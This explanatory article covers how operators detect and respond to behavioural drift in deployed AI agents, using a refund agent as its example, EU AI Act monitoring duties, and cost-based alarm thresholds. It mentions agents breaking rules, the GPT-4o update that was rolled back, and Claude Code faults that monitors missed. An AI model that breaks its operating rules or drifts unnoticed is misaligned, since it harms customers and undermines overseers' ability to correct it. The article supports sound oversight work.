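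A single violation is a fault, but it doesn't by itself show drift, and neither does a high violation rate. An agent that has always broken a rule in 1 of every 1,000 relevant cases, on average, has about a 37% chance of getting through its first 1,000 without a violation. Its first violation could then easily look like the start of a drift, even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed.

Fixed limits on a rate are less clear-cut. If a contract requires that at least 10% of each month's requests reach a human, and only 8% do, the shop has broken the contract. But if it requires the agent's underlying chance of escalation to stay above 10%, the shop could be meeting the requirement and still see only 8 escalations in 100 requests by chance. Whoever writes the limit should say which they mean.

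In some regulated uses, an unapproved change can itself be a violation. The European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI, requires certain systems to be checked against its requirements in a conformity assessment. The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, but a system that assesses whether people qualify for loans generally would. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 43*, on the European Commission's website, requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification".

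A change can count as a substantial modification under the EU AI Act without proof of harm. *Recital 128 Reassessment of conformity in the event of significant system changes*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, covers any change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system, as well as a new intended purpose. It exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use, if the provider planned the changes and had them assessed in advance. An operator of a high-risk system therefore can't dismiss an unexplained change just because nobody has been hurt. But a drift alarm doesn't prove a violation either, since the alarm may be false or the assessment may have covered the change.

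### What official guidance asks for

*Article 72* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) also requires providers of high-risk systems to actively collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and to use it to check that the system still complies. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and, where relevant, include analysis of interactions with other AI systems. Providers must also write a monitoring plan, and the Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance with a template for it. The article doesn't prescribe a drift measure, a baseline or an acceptable false-alarm rate.

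The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* also requires companies that use such a system to monitor its operation as the provider instructs. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind the law defines, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend use. This duty applies from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the category of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

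The duty to suspend either applies or it doesn't, but it depends on evidence that comes in degrees. The passage doesn't specify a probability, so it is unclear whether an alarm that correctly indicates harm 11% of the time gives a company "reason to consider" that there is a risk. The severity of the possible harm presumably matters, since it would be odd to treat an 11% chance of wrongly denied loans like an 11% chance of clumsy wording.

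In the United States, Rao and colleagues identify gaps in monitoring but don't set requirements. Participants in their workshops wanted "deviation thresholds", which are limits on how far a system can depart from a baseline before triggering a review or a correction. They also said the plan was unclear once a monitor detected an anomaly, and asked who was responsible for fixing problems.

One participant in the workshops warned that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. Complaints were the signal that changed in both of Anthropic's cases, but their number depends on how many customers have a problem and how many of them bother to write. The shop should compare the number of complaints with the usual number, as it does with approvals.

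### Setting the threshold by the costs of error

An operator can turn a probability into a decision by comparing the cost of acting with the cost of waiting. Let p be the probability that a harmful change has occurred, L the loss it would cause if left alone, and C the cost of an action that would prevent that loss. Waiting costs pL on average, so acting is worthwhile when

p > C/L

Suppose a harmful change costs the shop and its customers £5,000 a week. Having staff review recent decisions costs £200, so a review is worthwhile when the probability that an alarm reflects a harmful change is above 4%. Suspending the agent for a week and paying staff to decide every request costs £2,000, so suspension is worthwhile only above 40%. At 11%, the shop should review the decisions after an alarm but leave the agent running.

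The same reasoning supports matching the response to the strength of the evidence, much like the warning and drift levels in the Drift Detection Method. The shop could first repeat the measurement, then have staff examine the cases where the result changed. If the problem seems confined to faulty goods, it could send only those requests to a human. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o update in two stages. It added new instructions on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday.

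Weak evidence can justify an action that has little downside. Anthropic could not reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but undid the change there as a precaution. Delaying a release is also often a small loss compared with harming many users, which is a reason to take testers' doubts seriously even if they are usually mistaken.

After the Claude Code problems, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before wider release. If some users have the new version while others keep the old one, a difference between them can't come from a change in everyone's requests. But detecting a small effect requires large groups. An operator needs about 2,900 independent tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 80% to 77%. A short trial could also miss a fault that appears only after an hour of inactivity.

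### Combining signals of different kinds

A second signal is most useful if it responds to harm rather than to change in general. Suppose complaints rise clearly in 60% of weeks with a harmful change and in 5% of all other weeks, and are otherwise independent of the detector. Over the 1,000 weeks, complaints would accompany about 10 of the 16 alarms for harmful changes and about 6 of the other 124. The probability of harm when both signals move is about 61%, compared with 16% when a second replay confirms the first. At £5,000 a week, 61% is enough to justify suspending the agent.

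Complaints without an alarm also deserve attention. With the same figures, they would indicate a harmful change about 5% of the time, just enough to justify the £200 review. Both of Anthropic's cases began with users complaining while the company's tests raised no alarm.

These calculations fail if the signals share a cause. If a newspaper reports that the shop's agent has become meaner, complaints may rise even though the agent's decisions haven't changed. Two judges built on the same model may make the same mistakes, and a rating used in training can't independently confirm that the training worked. Waiting for signals to agree would also miss some harmful weeks, because complaints would not rise in 40% of them.

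### A log of approved changes

The shop can check whether a change in behaviour was intended by keeping a log of every change to the agent's instructions, model, tools and policies. Each entry should give the date, the kinds of request the change should affect, and by how much. If the shop tells the agent in May to be more generous about faulty goods and predicts 10 to 15 more approvals per 100 requests, a rise of 15 per 100 fits the prediction, but a fall in approvals for damaged goods in the same week does not.

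A log of changes is much more useful for finding harmful changes once the shop has confirmed that something changed. Suppose a logged change explains 72 of the 80 alarms for harmless changes and 8 of the 16 for harmful ones. Harmful changes then account for 10% of the explained alarms. They account for only 13% of the 60 unexplained alarms, because 44 of those are false. After a second replay removes most of the false alarms, harmful changes account for about 43% of the remaining unexplained alarms and still 10% of the explained ones.

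An approved change still needs a check for harm, because 10% is above the 4% that justifies a review. In the real cases, the GPT-4o update and all three changes to Claude Code were approved releases, so a reviewer who treated approval as proof of safety would have cleared all four.

The log also has to include changes that seem too routine to matter. When complaints about Claude jumped on August 29, 2025, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to traffic distribution, which looked like ordinary maintenance. Matching dates can also mislead when several changes overlap, as they did in both of Anthropic's cases. A better test is to undo one change for some of the traffic and see whether the old behaviour returns there. The shop can undo changes to its own instructions, but not a provider's changes to a rented model, which will appear in the log as unexplained drift.
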